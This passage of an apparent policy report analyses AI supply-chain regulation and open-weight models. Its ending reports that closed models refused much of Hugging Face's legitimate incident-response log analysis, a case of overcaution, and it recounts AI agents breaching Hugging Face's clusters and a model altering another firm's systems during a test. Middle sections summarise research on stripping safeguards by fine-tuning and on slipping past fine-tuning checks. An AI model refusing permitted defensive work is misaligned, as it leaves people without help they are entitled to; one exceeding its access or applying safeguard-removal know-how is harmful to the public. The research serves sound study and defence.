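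Backfiring also occurs in more complicated versions of the game. Laufer and colleagues added performance as a second property and ran nearly 50,000 versions with different floors and splits. Backfiring occurred under all three bargaining methods they tried, in cases where the specialist's floor was just below the unregulated level and the generalist's was much lower or absent. In a separate example with three specialists, a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the generalist stopped the backfiring.

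Few current rules resemble the dangerous case. China's Interim Measures come closest, and the EU's rules can have a similar effect when the upstream developer has excluded Europe. But neither sets a floor as the game defines it, and a developer like Moonshot, which runs its own chatbot in China, can't leave all compliance to others.

### Regulation as a commitment device

In the last row of the table, both companies face a floor. Both earn more than they did with no rule, and safety doubles. It is odd that they need a regulator to reach an outcome that is better for both.

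Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so each invests too little. Suppose the two agree to add 0.5 of safety each, and the generalist goes first and does so. The specialist would then earn 0.25 by also adding 0.5, but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. It therefore adds 0.25, and the generalist earns 0.125, less than it would have earned with no deal. The generalist foresees this and doesn't make the extra investment.

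A floor on the specialist removes the temptation, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device". They prove that for any split between the extremes, some small tightening helps both companies. The regulator sets the generalist's floor a small amount ε above the safety level the generalist would have chosen anyway, and the specialist's floor 2ε above the product's unregulated safety level. The researchers suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

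A contract might have the same effect if the generalist could check the specialist's work and withhold the model from a specialist that neglected safety. The game assumes that no such contract is possible and that customers pay for the extra safety. If customers didn't pay for it, a company would have no commercial reason to welcome a floor on itself, though it might still want one on its rivals.

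### A rule on the generalist alone

The row with a floor of 0.5 on the generalist and none on the specialist is closest to current law. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models and the three American state laws roughly follow this pattern.

In the game, this works fairly well. The generalist delivers a model with safety of 0.50, and the specialist adds 0.25, bringing the product to 0.75. The specialist adds as much as it did before, so there is no displacement. It also gets a windfall, because it can sell a safer product without paying for the improvement. The generalist's earnings fall by a third, and if the floor were above about 0.68, it would stop releasing the model.

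This good result depends on the specialist having neither a motive nor a way to make the AI model less safe. It has no motive because customers pay for safety, and no way because the game doesn't let the specialist's safety level (β₁) fall below the generalist's (β₀). When Laufer and colleagues simulate regulating the generalist alone, they even assume that the same minimum safety level applies to the specialist. People who fine-tune real open-weight models don't face such a limit.

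If the ban on lowering safety is lifted but customers still pay for safety, the specialist still wants to add 0.25 and the product still ends at 0.75. The result changes if customers also stop paying for safety.

In the version with two properties, the specialist can undo part of a safety floor that applies only to the generalist. Suppose customers pay for performance but not for safety, and revenue is still split equally. Suppose also that a "cross-term" of 0.5 in the specialist's cost formula makes performance cheaper to improve when safety falls, and that the generalist must meet a safety floor of 0.4. If the specialist can't lower safety, the product's safety ends at 0.40. If it can, its best move under the paper's formula is to cut safety by about 0.17 so that it can raise performance by 0.33 instead of 0.25. The product's safety then ends at about 0.23.

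So the specialist removes about two-fifths of the safety the generalist adds. The rule still makes the product safer, since without it the product would have had no safety at all.

In this example, the specialist removes 0.17 of safety from any model that has at least that much. A floor below 0.17 is useless because the specialist removes all the safety it requires, while a higher floor leaves more in place. But at a floor of 0.5, the generalist would pay for safety that earns it nothing, lose money, and withdraw.

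The specialist also cuts safety more when changing it costs less. The actual cost is a technical question that can't be settled with these games.

### Specialists that compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in a game where one provider, in the generalist's role, supplies a model to at least two competing firms. The firms lose money when the model causes an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider pays nothing for accidents, but the firms will pay higher fees for a safer model, which gives the provider some reason to invest in safety.

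The provider first decides how much safety-training data to collect, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then collect more data of their own and finally compete for customers.

Each firm has a safety target, K, beyond which more data would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. If the provider's data is worth N to the firm, the firm adds K − N, or nothing if N is already above K. Total safety investment is therefore the larger of K and N.

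A firm's own data is more useful to it than the provider's, which isn't specific to the firm's task. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm wants the level of safety it would get from 300 of its own training examples, and the provider's examples are worth only the square root of their number. If the provider collects 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of the firm's, so the firm adds 200. If a rule makes the provider collect 40,000, they are worth 200, so the firm adds only 100 and the total is still 300. The rule moves work from the firm to the provider without making the product safer. It would raise safety only if it required more than 90,000 examples.

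A floor on the firms changes nothing if it is below 300. If it is 400, the firms bring the total up to at least 400, and Tsoy proves that the provider never responds by investing less. Neither kind of floor can lower total safety investment in this game, though an upstream floor may fail to raise it.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their using stylised costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so the generalist can't cut back on safety without making the product worse unless a floor forces the specialist to fill the gap. Tsoy's firms fill the gap even without a floor because accidents cost them money, so a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

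Which game fits better may therefore depend on the kind of harm. Law firms will presumably judge Harvey by the finished product, so Harvey has a reason to aim for a safety target, as the firms in Tsoy's game do. A company has less reason to do so when the harm falls on strangers, as it does with fake intimate images or an attack on someone else's network. If the company's own target is close to zero, a minimum safety standard for the upstream developer raises safety without leading the company to cut its own effort, provided nobody removes the safeguards later. This reasoning goes beyond Tsoy's claims, since the game covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risk.

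Strict floors have drawbacks in this game too. They lower profits, and if they are strict enough, firms may refuse to use the model or the provider may leave the market. But moderate upstream floors can raise the industry's combined profit. The provider's work benefits every firm, but the fees don't fully compensate the provider, so without a rule it may invest too little.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a similar chain with one provider and two competing firms, but judges policies by how much consumers gain, not by safety. It finds that policies to increase price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices can give firms less reason to spend on fine-tuning, which reduces quality. As with the safety floors, a rule aimed at one decision changes another. But the model assumes that all fine-tuning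 happens on the provider's servers, so the results don't carry over easily to open weights.

### An exemption for open models

A law can also change how a developer releases its model. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, built a game about exemptions for open-source models like the one in the EU's AI Act. (The paper also circulates as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.)

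The generalist starts with a finished model whose performance is α₀. It chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). The law sets a threshold θ, which in this game measures openness, not safety. A generalist that stays below the threshold pays a penalty p, which represents the costs a law imposes on closed models but not on open ones. The specialist then improves the model's performance to α₁, and revenue equals α₁.

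Opening the model has several effects on the generalist. It loses some of its share δ of the revenue, because it can't charge for what it gives away, and it pays release costs that grow with α₀. In return it gains reputation, worth ε for each unit of performance, and saves hosting costs of c per unit, because users run the model themselves. Its earnings are:

Closed: (δ − c)α₁ − p

Open to the threshold: [εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − c(1 − θ)α₁

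Setting these equal gives the penalty at which the generalist doesn't care which it chooses:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Suppose the split is equal (δ = 0.5), ε = 0.15, c = 0.01, the threshold is 0.5, and performance is 1 both before (α₀) and after (α₁) the specialist's work. Opening the model is then more profitable than keeping it closed if the penalty exceeds 0.5 × 1.34, or 0.67. For a model five times as capable (α₀ = α₁ = 5), the penalty must exceed 3.35.

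The formula leaves out the generalist's option to withdraw. At a penalty of 0.67, the generalist loses 0.18 whether it opens the model or keeps it closed, so under the game's rules it would rather not release the model at all. A closed model stops being profitable once the penalty passes 0.49, or 2.45 for the more capable model. With an equal split, therefore, no penalty makes the generalist open the less capable model. It keeps that model closed up to a penalty of 0.49 and leaves the market above that.

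However, the two companies can bargain over the split, and a different split can make the policy work. If the generalist's share rose to 97%, it would earn a small profit of about 0.06 from opening the model, and it would choose to do so once the penalty passed roughly 0.91.

Qiu and colleagues give an example with a much weaker model, where α₀ is 0.1. With no rule, the generalist keeps the model closed and each company earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model as far as the threshold. The specialist can then do much more with it, and performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27. The specialist's earnings more than double to 0.109, while the generalist's rise to 0.058. The generalist now gets 97% of whatever it can still charge for.

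The game predicts that an exemption for open models will lead developers to open weaker models first. Developers earn a lot from keeping a strong model closed, so they will accept a larger penalty to do so. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties with features such as a model's performance, so that developers of strong models can't treat the penalties as an ordinary business expense.

The predicted effect is probably small under the EU's rules, because the paperwork that the exemption spares a developer is unlikely to cost as much as a successful closed model earns. Systemic-risk models don't qualify for the exemption, so p is zero for them and the formula predicts no push towards openness. The reported American exemption covered advanced models, but the testing was voluntary, so p was probably low there too.

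Even if an exemption did persuade a developer to publish its weights, this game couldn't show whether anyone was worse off, because it has no term for safety. It treats greater openness and better performance as gains, even when criminals benefit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the safety risks.

### Malicious users, rivals and enforcement

These games deal mainly with two of the four routes to displacement: companies cutting back their safety work and developers changing how they release a model. Laufer and colleagues rule out the removal of safeguards, and firms in Tsoy's game can only add safety. Users can't switch to a different developer's model in any of the games.

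The economic model has no malicious users, because everyone downstream in it is a business with a product to sell. Someone who downloads an AI model to write malware doesn't share revenue with the developer, won't leave the market when a floor makes safety too expensive, and would pay to avoid safeguards. Such users will also look for the least safe version they can find, so average safety is a poor measure of the danger. If two specialists sell products with safety of 0.75 and a third publishes a version with safety of 0.1, malicious users will seek out the 0.1 version.

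The games also assume that a regulator can measure and enforce safety. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for companies that fall below a safety floor, and Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. The American state laws set no required level of safety, so they give no obvious value for θG. There is also no way to convert the games' safety scores into harm. A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 might mean a few more rude answers or a much greater chance of disaster, so the games can't produce a displacement rate.

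The supply-chain games have one generalist each, so a regulated developer never loses customers to a foreign competitor. A separate literature models rivalry between developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several models of AI races, including one from 2016 in which the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. It also applies its own race model to the White House accord.

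The availability of other models matters most when a rule is strict. In Laufer and colleagues' game, if a floor pushes the generalist out of the market, the product disappears and both companies earn nothing. In the real market, the product's customers could download Kimi K3 the same day.

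## How much of an upstream developer's safety work can a fine-tuner undo?

In Laufer and colleagues' game, a specialist removes more safety when removing it is easier. With open-weight models, it can take very little effort. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original refused to discuss, according to the newspaper's own account, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). When the newspaper and the AI safety group Alice tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, it wrote stories describing child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card details.

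The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that those models had 13 million downloads. He said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person can download a model many times. The tests show that the altered models answer, but not that the answers are correct or would help anyone who couldn't find the information elsewhere.

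Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said much the same about Meta, but neither company claimed that its safeguards would withstand the technique.

### Four kinds of modification

Williams and colleagues distinguish modifications that raise a model's capabilities from those that weaken its safeguards. A person may make either kind of change with or without intending to increase the risk.

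| | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Raises capability | Someone adapts an image generator to make more realistic fake pictures of real people | A security firm makes a model better at finding software flaws so that it can fix them, and attackers use the same skill |
| Weakens safeguards | Someone strips the refusals from Llama 3.3 | A company fine-tunes a model on harmless data, and the model then refuses fewer dangerous requests |

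In 2023, several research groups showed that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safeguards.

Raising a model's capability can also take little computation. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of techniques for improving a finished model, such as writing better prompts or teaching it to use a web browser. Most improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many by more than a twentyfold one. A law that measures modifications by the computation they use, as the Commission's one-third marker does, can therefore miss large changes in what a model can do.

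### How far refusals give way

The Financial Times altered one model with one tool. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They excluded any result where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model is little help to a criminal.

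Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack, including five versions of a Llama model that researchers had given special defences.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The scores are also worst cases, each the highest from about 360 attempts, and an attacker who tries only once may do less well. But an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the result, so the worst case is probably the better guide to the risk from open weights.

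When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models scored as very harmful even though they had lost much of the competence that would make them dangerous. A study that reports only how often an altered model complies with harmful requests can therefore overstate the danger.

### Training meant to resist removal

Since 2023 researchers have proposed many ways to train a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen of them and identifies two broad strategies. Some defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to make it lose its general abilities in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker.

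Many of these defences rehearse the attack. During safety training, the developer simulates what a hostile fine-tuner would do and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. Zloczower and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to minimise as:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will publish, and θ′ for the same weights after the simulated attack. The first term is high if the published model is unsafe or unhelpful. The second is high if the attacked model has a property the developer wants to prevent, such as willingness to answer harmful requests, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The weakness is that θ′ comes from a simulated attack of one or a few steps, each a single update of the weights, while a real attacker can continue for as long as they like. The developer can't respond after release, so the defence has to be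 in place beforehand.

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether this matters by applying six of the defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples in three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), for a total of 72 runs on defended models.

All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than before. The average rise was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest was 0.02. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the data, about when it did in undefended models. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528.

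One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.07. But the protected Zephyr answered only 42.5% of general test questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much accuracy, and a longer attack might still have broken the defence. When VAA was used on Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.36 at the highest learning rate before falling back to 0.24, and the model's general score dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, which left the attacker with a much less useful model.

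The experiment used one set of harmful examples, ran each attack once, and did not test defences that try to erase harmful information from the finished model. Its main result still fits a wider pattern. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred.

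### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold hazardous information it has learned. A developer can instead filter that information out of the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Someone who then wants a dangerous model has to teach it the missing material, which takes more work than removing a refusal.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter searched each document for suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then judged some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The version with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training,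 and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the removed knowledge, although it quickly disabled the main rival defence. Filtering is therefore the only defence discussed here with good evidence that it withstands accidental damage by a downstream developer.

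Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would take close to ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost about $50, provided the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model.

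Data may well be the attacker's main expense. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection of fairly harmless texts. Its makers reported spending over $200,000 on the collection, its companion datasets and the accompanying tests. A dangerous collection could be much harder to assemble, because the attacker would need experts to recognise and write the material. How much protection filtering gives depends largely on how good the attacker's data has to be, which nobody knows.

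Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is easy to get. They trained protein models on data that left out proteins from viruses. Protein models learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to the largest model, at 3 billion parameters.

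The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins, which came from a public database, and recovered almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost about $47 to $79. It used at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train the model, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. In the one model size for which the researchers give figures, fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth of the performance it recovered.

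Recovery took more resources in larger models, which is encouraging for developers of systems like Kimi K3. But the largest of these models is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, so extending the trend that far is risky.

### Sharper filters and active suppression

A filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

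The factor of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it would be to teach the model what it missed. Against hostile fine-tuning, token filtering was ten times as robust as a leading method for erasing knowledge from a trained model.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering dangerous material out of training data could leave a model "naive" and unable to notice malicious use. But Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Other researchers, though, found that removing toxic text sometimes made models less resistant to manipulation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory procedure, which comes from a small share of documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as insulting people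 or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without specialist knowledge. If so, filtering offers little protection against abuse and harassment.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered data with weight adjustments that made the model worse at the unwanted subject, again medicine. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained only on filtered data. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance on the data they kept, though the trade-off improved as models grew. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' model, a $50 attack would cost about $1,000, which would deter a casual user but not a criminal group. The attack would also need 20 times as much data, which might be a greater obstacle.

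None of this stops a user from giving the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, largely prevented the models from using the passage. But when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage, every combination of defences failed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage may not need the model much. That argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, where a capable model could help connect many documents.

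### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Developers of closed models often let customers fine-tune them too. The customer uploads training data, and the developer runs the job and keeps the weights. The developer can therefore inspect the data, mix safety examples into the training, repair the model afterwards, or filter the finished model's outputs. Hossain and colleagues note that defences applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control.

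Such controls can fail. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, without triggering the checks on their data or on the model's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a closed model's safeguards, as it can an open model's.

It is harder to say how much protection these controls give. *TamperBench* includes attacks designed to slip past data checks, but it runs them with entirely harmful data, as someone who holds the weights could, so its scores measure what happens without checks. The main advantage of a closed service may be that a failure isn't permanent, because a developer that discovers an attack can shut down the altered model and tighten its checks.

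### Which duties survive publication

This evidence suggests judging any safety duty on an upstream developer by whether the required work still reduces risk once someone else has the weights and is willing to alter them.

Withholding a model's weights is the clearest case of a safeguard that a fine-tuner can't undo, because the fine-tuner never gets the weights unless someone steals them. For now, developers largely make that decision themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers have no shared standard for when to release a model. According to the person close to Meta, the company's policy is to hold back a model that poses a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. On the evidence above, refusal training shouldn't count as a sufficient mitigation.

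Filtering hazardous material out of the training data gives some protection against fine-tuning. Its effect stays in the weights, and it takes the developer little effort while making the attacker's task harder, especially where good data is scarce. A legal duty to filter would work better for biological and chemical weapons than for harassment or fraud. The law would also need to define carefully what to remove, because biologists and doctors have good uses for much of the same knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible way around this problem, in which the developer confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer could then publish a version without that part and offer the full version to trusted users.

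Testing modified versions before release tells a developer how dangerous its model could become in others' hands, though it doesn't make any copy safer. The finding remains useful after release. OpenAI delayed the 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI then judged the model no more dangerous than others already available, and that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. If the tests were sound, OpenAI had already taken such versions into account. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

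A duty to test only the model as published would miss most of the effect of fine-tuning, because the model's refusals would still be in place. Zloczower and colleagues recommend that tests track harmfulness as an attack continues, measure general ability alongside it, and run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. If a developer reports only that a model resisted 500 steps of an attack, a regulator learns little about what happens after 5,000. Williams and colleagues note that upstream developers also can't foresee every modification, so a good result before release may not hold for long.

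Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor or withdraw the copies other people hold. A duty to monitor can still apply to the developer's own service, as it would to Moonshot's service for Kimi K3, but users can avoid the monitoring by running the model elsewhere.

Refusal training fails against anyone who sets out to remove it, so the same legal duty can produce quite different amounts of safety. If a law requires developers to reduce the risk of misuse, a closed developer and an open-weight publisher might both respond with the same refusal training. The closed developer can back up its refusals with account checks and filters outside the model, while someone can remove the open-weight model's refusals in ten minutes.

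### Do removable safeguards still protect ordinary users?

Most people never fine-tune a model. A lawyer using a finished product, a teenager asking a chatbot about self-harm and a person with a passing violent impulse will all probably encounter the safeguards the product came with. A developer could therefore argue that refusal training is useful even if fine-tuning can remove it, just as seat belts are useful even though anyone can unbuckle them.

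An upstream developer's safety duty protects people who use the standard version of its model, which is a good reason to keep the duty. The protection is less certain once another company has modified the model. A downstream developer that fine-tunes on harmless data may weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and its customers have no way to tell. An upstream duty can't fix that, but the downstream developer could by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning. Under the EU's guidelines, it generally has no duty as a model provider to do so if the fine-tuning uses less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

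The argument is weakest for the most serious harms. Refusals may stop thousands of idle questions about pathogens but leave most of the danger in place if it comes from a few people willing to look for an altered copy of the model. They don't need technical skill to get one, because others have already made altered copies and put them online.

The 13 million downloads don't show whether stricter refusals also drive ordinary users to such copies, because the count includes people who wanted an unrestricted model all along.

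## Have developers and users moved towards less regulated models?

A rising number of downloads can't show displacement by itself, because open-weight models were getting cheaper and better in the same years that governments wrote their first AI rules. Better evidence would be a move that:

- begins after a rule takes effect, or after people learn that it is coming;
- is larger among the people or companies the rule affects than among similar ones it leaves alone;
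- can't be explained by price or quality.

Suppose a law required closed models to refuse questions about breaking into computer networks. If security firms then moved to open-weight models and accountants didn't, while prices stayed the same, the law would probably be the cause. If accountants moved just as fast, the cause would probably be something else.

Passing this test would show only that use has shifted. The shift counts as displacement if harm also rises. The source of the restriction matters too, because many limits on closed models are the developer's own policy. Repealing a law wouldn't bring back users who leave because of those limits.

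### Thresholds and borders

A developer that wanted to avoid rules that apply above a compute threshold could stop training just below it. Economists detect such avoidance in tax data by looking for "bunching", an unusual number of cases just under a line and a shortage just above it. A cluster of models just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, appearing only after lawmakers chose those numbers, would be good evidence that developers were avoiding the rules. Nobody appears to have found one, but few developers publish their training computation, and there may be too few models of that size for a cluster to stand out.

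A model can also fall below a threshold for engineering reasons. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. At six operations per active parameter per token, Meta would have had to train it on about 40 trillion tokens to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and on about 400 trillion to exceed the American states' threshold. Developers like this design because it makes a large model cheaper to train and run, so such a model could stay under the American threshold even if nobody at the company had considered the law.

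A developer would gain little by moving abroad, because the EU's duties would still apply unless it also gave up its European customers.

Meta has made a limited move away from EU regulation. Its licences for Llama 4 (2025) and the Llama 3.2 models that handle both images and text (2024) grant no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable. Privacy regulators had just objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, so privacy law is a more likely reason for the exclusion than the AI Act.

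The timing and wording of the licences both suggest a response to regulation, but they don't show that Europeans moved to less regulated models. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on the restricted models, and nobody appears to have tracked what European developers used instead.

### Why Meta published Muse Spark

Meta's Muse Spark is the most obvious candidate for a model whose developer decided to publish the weights to gain an exemption from review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) recounts that version 1.1, which was closed, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside testing company's mistake and altered another firm's internal systems. By 13 August Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, little more than a week after officials had reportedly told AI companies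 that the federal review would leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy objected that a plan to publish was no reason to exempt the new version from the testing its predecessor needed.

Meta released Muse Spark Open for download on 15 October. The model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

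The evidence points to competition as the reason Meta released Muse Spark Open, although the order of events fits displacement. Meta had been publishing the weights of its Llama models for years before any of these rules existed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has argued that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* describes the release as an attempt to strengthen Meta's position in a field where Chinese developers have been gaining. In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85.

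The exemption also had little value, because it covered only a voluntary review and was already in doubt by mid-August. Publishing the weights did not reduce Meta's duties under the American state laws, or under EU law if the model carries systemic risk. Meta says the model passed release criteria drawn from its own safety framework.

Meta kept its stronger models behind its own service. Qiu and colleagues' game predicts that an exemption will lead companies to release weaker models first, but a company that wasn't considering an exemption would also sell its best model and give away a lesser one. Meta's choice therefore doesn't show whether an exemption influenced the company.

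Companies can also respond to a rule by trying to change it. MacCarthy attributes the reported exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Both opposed proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and he thinks they won more than they needed.

### Downloads and usage

Download statistics mostly compare countries. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports Hugging Face's finding that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. Those shares change when someone switches from Llama to Alibaba's Qwen, which are both open models, so a change in them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has moved from a closed model to an open one.

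The best sources for that comparison are gateways, services that pass software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. On OpenRouter, one of the largest, open-weight models from China accounted for only 1.2% of tokens in late 2024, but their share peaked at almost 30% during 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese developers handled more than 45%, according to the Manhattan Institute. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries had reached 69.1% in one week by mid-2026.

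A company's use can grow even as its share falls. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that total traffic grew 11.1 times in the year to April 2026, so a company whose share halved would still have handled more than five times as many tokens as a year earlier.

Vercel runs another gateway, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports spending as well as volume. These are the shares that went to open-weight models:

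| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |

The growth continued into August. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record daily share of 62% on 22 August. The daily and monthly figures may not match exactly, because the monthly ones count only four Chinese companies that serve their own models on the gateway.

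Gateway customers are software developers. The figures leave out people who use a chatbot's own app and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

### Is price the reason?

In June, the average open-weight token on Vercel's gateway cost about a tenth as much as the average closed one, based on each type's share of volume and spending. The Manhattan Institute says Chinese models win largely on price. Any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, and competition among those hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Dataconomy reports that free use offered by programming tools increased the token count of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model.

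Price alone can't explain which models customers choose. Tunguz (2025), writing about OpenRouter's 2025 data, noted that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand, because customers keep paying for closed models for critical work. Vercel's figures for July suggest that quality mattered too. The average open-weight token cost about a sixth as much as a closed one, up from a tenth, and open-weight models still gained share, so some customers had evidently started paying for better open models.

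Vercel found that July's shift was concentrated in consumer products. Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in a month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. If users were trying to avoid safeguards, the shift should be largest in work that closed models often refuse, such as security research. Models rarely refuse to manage someone's calendar, but an assistant that does this uses a lot of tokens, so a cheaper model saves a lot of money.

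Customers stayed with closed models because mistakes were costly. In June, Anthropic, whose models are closed, received at least 72% of the spending on programming agents, back-office agents and tools that build apps.

No rule explains the timing of the shift either. Chinese open-weight models were already gaining popularity during 2025, before California's law took effect, and the paperwork it requires wouldn't normally change the answers or prices customers see. On this evidence, safety law caused little or none of the general shift towards open weights.

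### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Hugging Face switched models because of safeguards, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes. In July 2026 a system of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process data for the site. The agents took control of the machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, carrying out many thousands of separate actions.

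Hugging Face used its own AI agents to read the intruder's log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents had to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company first sent the material to leading closed models. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked them. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

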